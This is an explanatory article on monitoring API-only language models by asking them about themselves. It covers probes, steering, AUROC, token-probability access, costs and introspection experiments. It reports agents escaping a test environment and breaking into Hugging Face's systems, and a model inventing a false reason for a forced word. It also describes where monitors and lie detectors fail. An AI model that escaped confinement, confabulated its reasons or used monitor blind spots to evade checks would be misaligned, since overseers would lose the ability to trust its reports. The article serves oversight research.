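# Self-report as a monitoring tool for language models available only through an API

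## What an API shows and what it means to monitor by asking

Self-report monitoring checks a language model by asking it about itself while it works. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The assistants most people know are language models with extra training in following instructions. Users can read what an assistant writes, and they can also ask it whether its last answer is right, whether it kept to its instructions, or how it is doing. The model's answer is a self-report. A monitor is a procedure that repeats the check throughout the model's use and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit.

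Most customers and outside testers reach the leading models through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text to the maker's computers and get text back. Asking the model about itself is one of the few monitoring tools they have. A model that follows instructions will answer almost any question about itself, but it is much harder to establish whether the answer contains information about the thing asked.

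### What comes back through the API

A model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training and normally fixed afterwards. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A customer with API-only access gets neither the weights nor the activations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term black-box access for cases where an evaluator can only query the model and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to retrain it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing*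 (2026) points out that even this much access is at the developer's discretion. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give an example in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days and could not query the main model involved.

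Paying customers rarely see a model's raw chain of thought, which would seem the natural place to look for what the model is doing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the raw reasoning stays hidden and customers get a summary only if they request one. They can also see how many reasoning tokens the model used, and they pay for those tokens. Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts to customers who switch them on. Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model gave to a few candidate tokens, though J_Kvt complains in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer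 forum, that the newest Gemini models no longer supply them.

### Probes and steering

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its states in other ways. The most common is a probe, a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used a typical method to build probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity). For the wellbeing probe, they had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. The difference, after some rescaling, is a list of numbers *v*. To apply the probe to new text, researchers take the activations *h* at the same layer and compute *s* = *h* · *v*, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding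 the products. A high *s* means the activations lie towards the happy end.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's internal state instead of measuring it. While the model generates its reply, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. If replies turn cheerful when α is positive and gloomy when it is negative, the direction has something to do with how the model behaves and doesn't just happen to separate two sets of text. Martorell and Bianchi checked this using a second model as judge, which picked the response steered towards the named end more often than chance for every model and every concept.

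Both procedures need the weights because they work on intermediate steps of the computation, and an ordinary API exposes only the input and output. The model's developer could run them for an outsider. Charnock and colleagues discuss "structured access", in which evaluators use some internal tools through a special interface without having a copy of the model. Ordinary customers don't have such an interface.

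### Why the method applies to any model that follows instructions

Asking the model avoids all of this. The question is sent as an ordinary message, and the answer comes back as ordinary output. Nobody has to train anything for the particular model, and the same question can be sent to models from different developers.

Martorell and Bianchi's experiment took more work for probes than for self-reports. They studied eight models from three families. A direction found in one model doesn't apply to another, so they had to build 32 probes, one for each combination of model and concept, and choose the best layer for each. For the self-reports, they needed only four questions. The one for wellbeing began "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" and every model got it in the same form.

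Monitoring by asking can be useful for models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter asked models follow-up questions after they had answered a problem, and used the probabilities of the replies to predict whether the answer was correct. The predictions were reliable on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and in some cases better than predictions made from the models' activations. The method requires training a simple linear formula to turn the replies into a prediction, but the formula runs outside the model and needs only data that some APIs return.

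Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in a reply, which limits what a customer can ask in practice. Asking for a single number is different, but a question that invites a long account of the model's thoughts could be refused.

A language model can answer questions about its internal state without the answers being true. It assigns a probability to every possible next token whatever the question is, so it always produces some text, and its training in following instructions makes that text look like what the user requested. If told to rate their toothache from 0 to 9 and output only a digit, many models would presumably output a digit, even though they have no teeth. Martorell and Bianchi computed an average rating from the model's probabilities for the ten digits and ignored every other token, so their method was bound to return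 a number between 0 and 9. This is convenient for monitoring, but it is not evidence that the number measures anything. An answer in fluent sentences is not evidence of this kind either, since models have learned from the many replies people have written to "how are you?"

### Three things to ask about

Questions to a model about itself have three main targets, which differ mostly in how an outsider could check the answers.

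| Target | Example of a question | What can check the answer | Can an API customer run the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal state | How focused are you right now, from 0 to 9? | A probe for the same state | No, it needs the weights |
| The correctness of an answer | How likely is it that your last answer is right? | An answer key | Yes, on problems with known answers |
| Conduct | Did you break any of your instructions? | A record of the model's actions | Yes, as far as the record goes |

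An answer key is the cleanest of these checks because the correct answers don't depend on what the model reports. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra whatever confidence the model reports. A tester can also easily collect thousands of such cases.

A model's reports about its conduct can be checked nearly as well when the conduct leaves traces. For example, a log of the files an assistant opened or the commands it ran can contradict its account of them. But a log can't show whether a false reply is a lie or an honest mistake, because the text looks the same. An auditor in the field has no label to distinguish the two. The data that Goyal and colleagues used to train lie detectors do have such labels, and count a reply as a lie only if someone had instructed the model to deceive and it answered wrongly on a statement that it otherwise gets right.

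Self-reports about internal states are the hardest to check. The only direct check is to probe the model's internals, which an API customer cannot do. Martorell and Bianchi also concede that their probes may capture something closer to the mood a text expresses than a state the model has apart from that text. So when a model's rating of its own state disagrees with a probe, at least one of them is not measuring what its name suggests, and finding out which takes further experiments.

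### The human precedent

Psychologists have long asked people to put numbers on their own states. In ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people several times a day to rate statements about how they feel at that moment. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* examines eleven such statements, including "I feel cheerful" and "I can concentrate well". *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* describes a technique from attention research in which experimenters interrupt people at unpredictable moments during a task and ask whether they had just been thinking about the task. Psychologists call these interruptions thought probes, which are unrelated to the probes used to read a model's activations.

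The discipline's rule is that researchers should use a scale only if it agrees with other evidence. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) lists what repeated mood ratings must do before they are worth including in a clinical trial. They must be reliable, relate to established questionnaires without duplicating them, and change when a treatment works. They must also predict some improvement that matters to the patient, and do so better than the established questionnaires alone. Attention can also be measured without self-report, for example by how much a person's reaction times vary from one moment to the next.

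The precedent from psychology is partly a warning, because psychologists fairly often adopt convenient self-report questions before validating them. Several studies used the eleven mood statements before anyone validated them. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that little published work had examined whether reports of mind wandering are valid, even though research relying on them had grown rapidly for fifteen years.

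What people report about their own attention can depend partly on how often they are asked. In *How few and far between?*, Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013) gave people a tedious attention task and varied how often they interrupted it to ask about mind-wandering. People were more likely to report that their minds had wandered when the interruptions were further apart. Frequent questions may have kept them on task, or the questions may have changed how they judged themselves.

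### What a valid report needs

Validity is the degree to which a self-report measures what its question asks about. For a language model it comes down to four requirements.

For self-report to work, the model must have access to what it is asked about. If the question is about its conduct, much of the evidence is in the conversation, which the model can reread. It may not have access to its earlier reasoning. In the example conversation in OpenAI's documentation, messages carry over from one step to the next but reasoning does not, so a model asked to explain an earlier choice may have only the same visible text as its questioner. To report an internal state, the model has to get information from its activations into the words of its answer. Experiments on open-weight models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found such information that was present inside the model but missing from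 its verbal report.

Self-report can be used to monitor a model's internal state only if the model's answers depend on that state. Being able to question the model doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that has learned to sound content might rate its wellbeing at 8 in every conversation, whatever its activations are. The direct test is to change the internal state through steering, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the rating changes accordingly.

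The answer must also be specific, which means that a rating should follow the state it names more closely than other states, and the subject it describes more closely than other subjects. Suppose a model's happiness rating rises as much with its interest probe as with its happiness probe, and its rating of the user's happiness rises in step. The rating then reflects some general pleasantness in the exchange, and a monitor that raised an alarm about the model's wellbeing would be misreporting what it had found.

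Last, asking about something must not change it before the model answers. A question adds new text to the model's input, which produces new activations, and Martorell and Bianchi found that their rating questions did shift the states being rated. This is less of a problem for the other two targets, because later questions don't change whether an earlier answer was right or whether a file was deleted.

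A monitor can be useful without meeting all four. Sam and colleagues' formula would work even if a model's replies to the follow-up questions were false, as long as they were false in a regular way, because it relies only on which patterns of reply go with correct answers. Predicting errors this way would not justify a claim that the model knows when it is wrong.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

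Suppose a tester has ten finished conversations and knows from the logs that the model broke an instruction in four of them. After each conversation, the tester asks the model to rate from 0 to 9 how likely it is to have broken an instruction. The ratings are 9, 7, 5 and 2 for the four conversations where it did, and 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0 for the other six.

If the alarm goes off at 5 or above, it catches three of the four bad conversations, so the hit rate (the share of bad conversations that set it off) is 75 per cent. It also goes off for one of the six good conversations, so the false-alarm rate (the share of good conversations that set it off) is about 17 per cent. Lowering the limit to 2 raises the hit rate to 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 50 per cent. Because the trade-off between the two rates changes with the limit, a single pair of rates is a poor measure of how good the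 ratings themselves are.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all the limits. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case, here a bad conversation, scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Four bad and six good conversations make 24 pairs. The ratings of 9 and 7 each exceed the ratings of all six good conversations, the 5 exceeds five of them and the 2 exceeds three. The bad conversation therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If the model had rated every conversation one point lower, the AUROC would be the same, but an alarm fixed at 5 would have missed another bad conversation.

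Goyal and colleagues used this measure to estimate how much lie detection suffers without access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks to recognise lies by four open-weight models. Networks without access to the activations reached an AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 labelled transcripts, while networks with access to one layer needed only 100 transcripts to reach 0.92. The gap varied between models, since detectors that had only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another. The benefit of full access was also smaller than it seemed, because detectors with access to several layers and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds.

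## Asking the question and reading the answer as a number

A monitor compares a number with a limit, so a tester has to get a number out of the model's answer. The tester can ask for a rating from 0 to 9, but a model tends to print the same digit in one conversation after another, even when the probabilities it assigns to the digits have changed. The precision of the measurement depends largely on whether the API returns those probabilities.

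### One measurement, step by step

Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* gives an example. A user tells LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, about a move to a new city and asks how to decide what to get rid of. The model suggests sorting everything into three piles. To take a measurement, the tester copies the conversation up to the end of this reply and adds a message asking the model to rate how happy it is right now from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. The model answers 5. The tester records the answer and discards the copy. The user's next message, about sentimental items, goes to the original conversation, which contains neither the question nor the 5.

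Martorell and Bianchi call this a measurement replay. It works because a language model retains nothing between requests, so sending the same input puts it back at the same point. They generated the conversations before measuring anything, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. A live monitor could make its copies during the conversation.

Leaving the questions in the conversation would spoil later measurements. The model's earlier ratings would become part of its input, and a model that has already answered 5 three times may well answer 5 again. The questions could also change the conversation, since the user would keep interrupting a discussion about moving house to ask about the assistant's mood.

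A replay also lets the tester put different questions to the model at the same point. Martorell and Bianchi asked 18. They asked how happy the model was, how happy it had felt while writing its last response, how happy the assistant seemed and how happy the user seemed. They asked the same four questions about interest, focus and impulsivity, and added two about how long and how formal the last response was. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. This keeps the questions out of the original conversation, but a question can still disturb the model's state in its copy.

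On a commercial API, an exact copy of a conversation may need more than the visible messages. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the GPT-5.6 models, unlike older ones, by default reuse their hidden reasoning from earlier turns. A customer who manages the conversation history by hand and doesn't let OpenAI store it has to send this reasoning back in encrypted form. A tester who copies only the visible messages therefore leaves out part of the input the model had in the original conversation.

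### Three ways to read the answer

The simplest reading of the model's token probabilities is the most likely digit. Researchers call this greedy decoding, and a customer gets it by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, to 0. At higher temperatures the model draws a digit at random, with likelier digits coming up more often, and the tester reads this sampled digit. The tester can also ignore the printed digit and average over all ten possibilities, weighting each by its probability:

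expected rating = Σ *i* · P(*i*) = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 9 · P(9)

Here P(*i*) is the probability of the digit *i*. APIs usually return the natural logarithm of a probability, called a logprob, so a logprob of −0.51 means a probability of e^−0.51, or 0.6. A model can have several tokens for one digit, for example with and without a space in front. Martorell and Bianchi added the probabilities of each digit's tokens, then rescaled the ten totals to sum to 1. The rescaling made little difference, since the digits had 99.9 per cent of the probability on average and at least 72 per cent in every answer.

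The scale from 0 to 9 is convenient because each rating fits into one token. On a scale from 0 to 100, some models would need two or more tokens for a rating such as 75, so the probabilities of the first token would not give the probability of each rating.

Suppose a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.6, the digit 6 a probability of 0.3 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. The most likely digit is 5, a sampled digit could be any of the three, and the expected rating is 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1 = 5.5. If the probabilities one turn later are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the expected rating rises to 5.65. The most likely digit is still 5, so a monitor that reads only that digit would not detect the change. In the conversation about moving house, the model printed 5 and the expected rating was 5.29.

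The variance, the average squared distance from the expected rating, is also worth recording. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.45. A model that gives 0 and 9 a probability of one half each has an expected rating of 4.5, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5. The variance is 20.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and 4.5 is a fair description of the answer only in the second.

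### How much the printed digit loses

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), an earlier version of *Don't Ask*, appeared in March 2026. Martorell mainly studied a three-billion-parameter version of LLaMA in 40 conversations of ten turns. The most likely digit hardly varied across conversations. At a given turn, the 40 conversations produced between 1.1 and 3.9 different digits on average, depending on the question. For impulsivity, the model gave the same digit in all 40 conversations at each of the first eight turns. For focus, it did so from the fourth turn to the last.

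Martorell measured the spread of the ratings by their entropy, which is 0 bits if every rating is the same and 3.32 bits if ten values are equally common. Across the four questions, the entropy was 0.03 to 1.1 bits for the most likely digit, 0.68 to 2.1 bits for the sampled digit and 3.1 to 3.7 bits for the expected rating.

These figures exaggerate the advantage of the expected rating. Ten values can have at most 3.32 bits of entropy, so Martorell must have sorted the expected ratings into steps finer than whole digits. Finer steps raise the entropy whether or not the extra decimals contain any information.

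In the later revision, Martorell and Bianchi made the comparison fairer by sorting all three readings into the same ten bins, for 32,000 answers from eight models. The most likely digit again had the lowest entropy, between 0.53 and 1.06 bits, but the expected rating now had about the same entropy as the sampled digit. They also calculated how closely each reading followed the output of a probe for the same state, read where the model begins its answer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

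| State | Entropy, sampled digit (bits) | Entropy, expected rating (bits) | Correlation with probe, most likely digit | Correlation with probe, sampled digit | Correlation with probe, expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 1.69 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

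The expected rating had the highest correlation in all four rows, though the difference is negligible for impulsivity. For wellbeing and interest, the sampled digit did worse than the most likely digit despite its greater spread, because part of that spread comes from random sampling. High entropy is therefore a poor reason to prefer one way of reading the answer. The table is good evidence that the expected rating loses less information than a printed digit, but it doesn't establish whether even a correlation of 0.44 is enough to call a rating valid.

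The results were similar for trends over the ten turns of the March experiment. The expected rating showed a reliable trend for all four states, the most likely digit for three, and the sampled digit for only two.

### Estimating the expected rating from repeated answers

A tester who gets only text can still estimate the expected rating by replaying the same question many times and averaging the digits. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the true expected rating, and it equals √(variance ÷ number of answers). With a variance of 0.45, ten answers give a standard error of about 0.21, 45 answers give 0.1, and 180 give 0.05.

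Comparing two turns is harder because both averages contain error. In the example, the expected rating rose from 5.5 to 5.65. With 45 answers at each turn, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, as large as the change, so the tester couldn't tell the rise from chance.

Estimating an average over many conversations takes far fewer samples per conversation than estimating the rating of a single one. A company that wants the average rating across 1,000 conversations can sample one digit from each. If the variance within each conversation is 0.45, sampling contributes a standard error of only about 0.02 to that average, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between conversations.

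At temperature 0, the model will give much the same answer 45 times, so the repetition is wasted. At 1, each digit comes up with the probability the model gives it. Martorell sampled at 0.8, which favours the more likely digits. In the example, this would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, and the average would settle at 5.41 instead of 5.5, however many samples the tester took. This shift would do little harm if it were constant, but its size depends on the shape of the distribution.

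Some APIs return only the probability of the printed token, not those of the alternatives. Each replay then reveals a digit and its exact probability. Once the tester has seen 5, 6 and 7 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 1 and the tester can calculate the expected rating exactly. In this example, that takes about 11 replays on average.

### Which models return token probabilities

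Martorell and Bianchi ran models on their own machines, so they could see every probability. That access has become rare for the leading commercial models.

| Models | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | Not stated in the guide to the models |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning switched off | From none to 20 in users' tests |
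| Gemini 3 series | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Claude | Not offered historically | None |

OpenAI has a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the temperature setting and any requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, has that option, so a tester of either model has to work from sampled answers and cannot choose the temperature.

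Even where the option exists, it does not always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compared several models with reasoning off. All returned the probability of the printed token. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when users requested two or more. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from its smaller "mini" version. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that the probabilities come back empty when the customer forces the answer into a fixed format, which would otherwise be an obvious way to ensure that the answer is a digit.

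Google has moved away from offering token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, as a way to see how a model chooses its words. About a year later, a reply to J_Kvt's complaint on Google's forum confirmed that Google had intentionally left them out of the Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

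The change came with little warning for some customers. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and then returned an error. A monitor that relies on the expected rating could lose its readings the same way. Replacing them with sampled digits would change the amount of noise in every comparison with earlier results.

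Anthropic's API for Claude has historically returned text without token probabilities, so testers of Claude should plan to sample.

An API that returns 20 alternatives will usually include every digit with a noticeable probability. If the list is shorter, the tester can still calculate a range for the expected rating. If the API in the example returned only the digits 5 and 6, a probability of 0.1 would be unaccounted for. These digits contribute 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8 to the expected rating. The missing 0.1 adds between 0 and 0.9, depending on which digits it belongs to, so the expected rating is between 4.8 and 5.7.

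### What reasoning before the answer changes

When a model reasons first, the probabilities of the final digit mean something different. Suppose the working ends with the conclusion that 6 is about right. The model will then give the digit 6 a probability close to 1, and the expected rating from that one answer will be almost exactly 6, with almost no variance. On another run the working may end at 5. The uncertainty is still there, but it now lies in which line of working the model happens to write. In symbols,

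P(*i*) = Σ P(*r*) · P(*i* | *r*)

where *r* stands for a possible piece of working, P(*r*) is the chance that the model writes it, and P(*i* | *r*) is the probability of the digit *i* after that working. If 60 per cent of runs end at 5, 30 per cent at 6 and 10 per cent at 7, the expected rating over all runs is still 5.5, but no single run shows it. There are far too many possible pieces of working to list, so the tester has to sample complete answers. Token probabilities would save very little work here even if the API returned them.

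Reasoning may also change the overall distribution of ratings. A model's reasoning might include the point that AI systems usually deny having moods, or that a helpful assistant should sound content, and the model might then give a digit to match. The rating would depend on that reasoning as well as on whatever state the model was in when the question arrived. Martorell and Bianchi tested only ratings given immediately, without reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which users cannot prevent from reasoning before it answers.

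Switching reasoning off for the replay, if the model allows it, brings the procedure closer to theirs. But if the original conversation used reasoning, the tester is then measuring the model in a different setting.

### What a reading costs

Replaying short conversations takes little compute. Martorell and Bianchi ran about 290,000 replays and other generations on two workstations in roughly 225 hours of processor time, or about three seconds each. They kept the messages short so that they could measure every turn many times.

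When a conversation is long, nearly all the cost comes from the input. The question takes about 40 tokens and the answer one, but the model has to process the whole conversation before it can answer. Prompt caching reduces this cost because the provider stores its work on the beginning of an input and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text this way for GPT-5.6 and says later reads are discounted, but not by how much.

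Suppose a read costs a tenth of the normal price and the conversation is 50,000 tokens long. The table gives the input cost in units of the price of one ordinary input token.

| Number of replays | Without caching | With caching, conversation not yet stored | With caching, conversation already stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (token probabilities) | 50,040 | 62,540 | 5,040 |
| 45 (sampled digits) | 2,251,800 | 284,300 | 226,800 |

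Without caching, a tester who has to sample pays 45 times as much as one who can read the probabilities. Caching cuts the cost of the 45 replays to about an eighth. If the conversation is not yet stored, caching costs more than it saves for a single replay, but it saves money from the second replay onwards as long as reading the stored text costs less than three quarters of the normal price. The tester should send one replay first and the rest after the text has been stored, so that they can reuse it.

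Changing the reasoning effort can cancel the saving. *Using GPT-6* advises customers to leave the effort setting unchanged to keep the cached text. A tester who runs a conversation on GPT-6 Sol at medium effort and replays it at "none" to get token probabilities may therefore pay the full input price. OpenAI offers a way to change the effort within a conversation without losing the cache, but it doesn't work everywhere.

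Reasoning also adds output tokens. If the model writes 200 tokens of working before each digit, the customer pays for an extra 9,000 tokens over 45 answers. At an assumed six times the input price, they would add 54,000 to the figures in the bottom row.

Measuring every turn costs even more. Suppose the 50,000 tokens make up 100 turns of 500 tokens each. Replaying the conversation once per turn takes about 2.5 million input tokens in total. An ordinary chat application processes about the same number, because it sends the full history with every new message. Without caching, asking one question per turn therefore roughly doubles the input bill, and taking 45 samples per turn multiplies it by about 46.

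## Why information inside the model may not reach the answer

Information can be present in a model's activations and still be missing from its reply. Training can give the model a standard answer to a question about itself, whatever its internal state. The answer can also depend heavily on how the tester words the question and on what kind of situation the model infers it is in. Taking more samples makes a rating more precise, but that doesn't help if the model's internal state had no influence on the rating.

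### Concept injection

Steering can show whether a report depends on an internal state, because the researcher creates the state and so knows what it is. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, steered Anthropic's Claude models with a method he calls concept injection. To get a direction for bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words.

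Lindsey then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the direction for a concept while the model read the question and replied, and in control trials he added nothing.

At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the models that Anthropic had released to customers claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Lindsey looked for cases in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written several sentences about bread could work out from its own text that something is pushing it towards bread. The injections were not simply making the models agreeable,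 because the models did not say yes more often when he injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no.

For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC equals ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2, so 20 per cent hits with no false alarms gives 0.60. This slightly underrates the model, because Lindsey counted a hit only if the model also named the concept. Still, one of the two best models he tested failed in four out of five trials, even with the layer and strength chosen to favour it.

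Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's answer about its intentions can depend on its internal state, as a valid report should, and still be false. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But when he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason.

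### Reports at chance in eight open-weight models

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara found no comparable ability in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered its computation at one point while it processed them, and asked whether anything had changed. He compared the answers with those from otherwise identical sham runs in which he altered nothing.

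The project took more than 78,000 measurements, but its main result comes from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs. Their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. With so many pairs, Ferrara could rule out an AUROC above about 0.5015, and even that would be too close to chance for any monitor to use. The comparison across all eight models also came out at chance, but it has only 508 pairs, so the evidence about the other six is much weaker.

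Qwen and Mistral failed in opposite ways. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen reported no change in every run it answered, real or sham. Mistral reported a change in 95 per cent of the real runs and 90 per cent of the sham runs. A tester who looked only at the real runs would have concluded that Mistral detected changes almost perfectly.

Ferrara then checked whether the activations of these two models contained the missing information. A linear probe distinguished real from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral; guessing would give 50 per cent in both. On later layers, closer to the model's output, the probe made no errors on 48 test cases. He also gave a copy of Qwen extra training on 800 examples, half with an alteration and half without. The copy then answered correctly in all 100 sham runs and all 100 altered runs, which used alterations that were not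 in its training examples, for an AUROC of about 1.0.

The probe result is less surprising than it may sound, because an alteration in one layer usually leaves some trace in later ones, and a formula can be trained to detect it. This doesn't mean that the original Qwen had any way to use the trace when answering a question. The trained copy is better evidence on that point, since a fairly small amount of training was enough to get information from the activations into the answer, through a route that was missing or unused before.

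Some of the information did appear in the models' stated confidence. Ferrara also asked the models how sure they were of their answers. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones, and it separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. A monitor that recorded only the yes-or-no answer would have missed this difference. The finding is fragile because Qwen had the best result of the eight models, Ferrara did not correct for selecting it, and he found no equally clear case among the other seven. The drop in confidence could also come from general disruption of the model's computation.

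### How the two studies differ

Lindsey and Ferrara both altered a model's activations and asked it about the alteration, but they had little else in common.

| | Lindsey | Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1 | Eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights |
| Alteration | Adding a direction that represents a word | Removing, rescaling, replacing or adding noise to activations |
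| Place and strength | Chosen for the best results | Mainly one layer, with strength varied in two models |
| Form of the answer | Free text | A fixed data format |
| Result | About 20% hits, no false alarms in 100 trials | AUROC of 0.5007 |

Other researchers have repeated Lindsey's result in open-weight models, so closed weights are not what sets Claude apart. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated it in Gemma3-27B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, both many times larger than any model Ferrara tested. Size may explain part of the gap, but Lindsey found that, apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, the more capable Claude models did not do reliably better.

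The kind of alteration probably matters too. When Lindsey injected random directions instead of concepts, Opus 4.1 detected them only at high strength, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. Ferrara's alterations didn't represent any concept either. The answer format may matter as well. Macar and colleagues found that requiring a reply in the form "Detection: Yes/No" suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

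Small models can report some things about injections, depending on the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, also one of Ferrara's eight models, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. The model's apparent success on yes-or-no questions came entirely from a general shift towards saying yes. But it could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 per cent, and it could tell the stronger of two injections from the weaker with 83 per cent accuracy. The shift towards yes cannot explain either result. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. Ferrara instead asked some of his models for the number of the layer where the alteration was made, and in about four trials out of five they replied that they couldn't name one.

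### Noticing a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent replies at the most favourable layers, but it never named the right concept in more than 14 per cent. The two models tested raised no false alarms in a total of 80 control trials.

When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and Llama, the models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected content, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it, such as "ice" for "snow".

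Other experiments separated detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began its reply, the model detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept less, at least for injections in the later layers. Right guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. This fits a process in which the model detects something odd, reports it, and then either makes up the content or gradually moves towards the right word because the injection is still influencing its output.

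Some of Qwen's apparent detections of injected thoughts were also suspect. At many layers, it was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its answers distinguished the two cases, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it now felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the ability to detect injections is real, because injections led Qwen to report receiving a thought more often than they led to these absurd answers. However, the raw rate of yes answers overstates that ability considerably.

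Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models are detecting their internal state in particular even when they notice that something has changed. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from manipulations of their input text, so they may be responding to anything unusual in either. The researchers also re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models.

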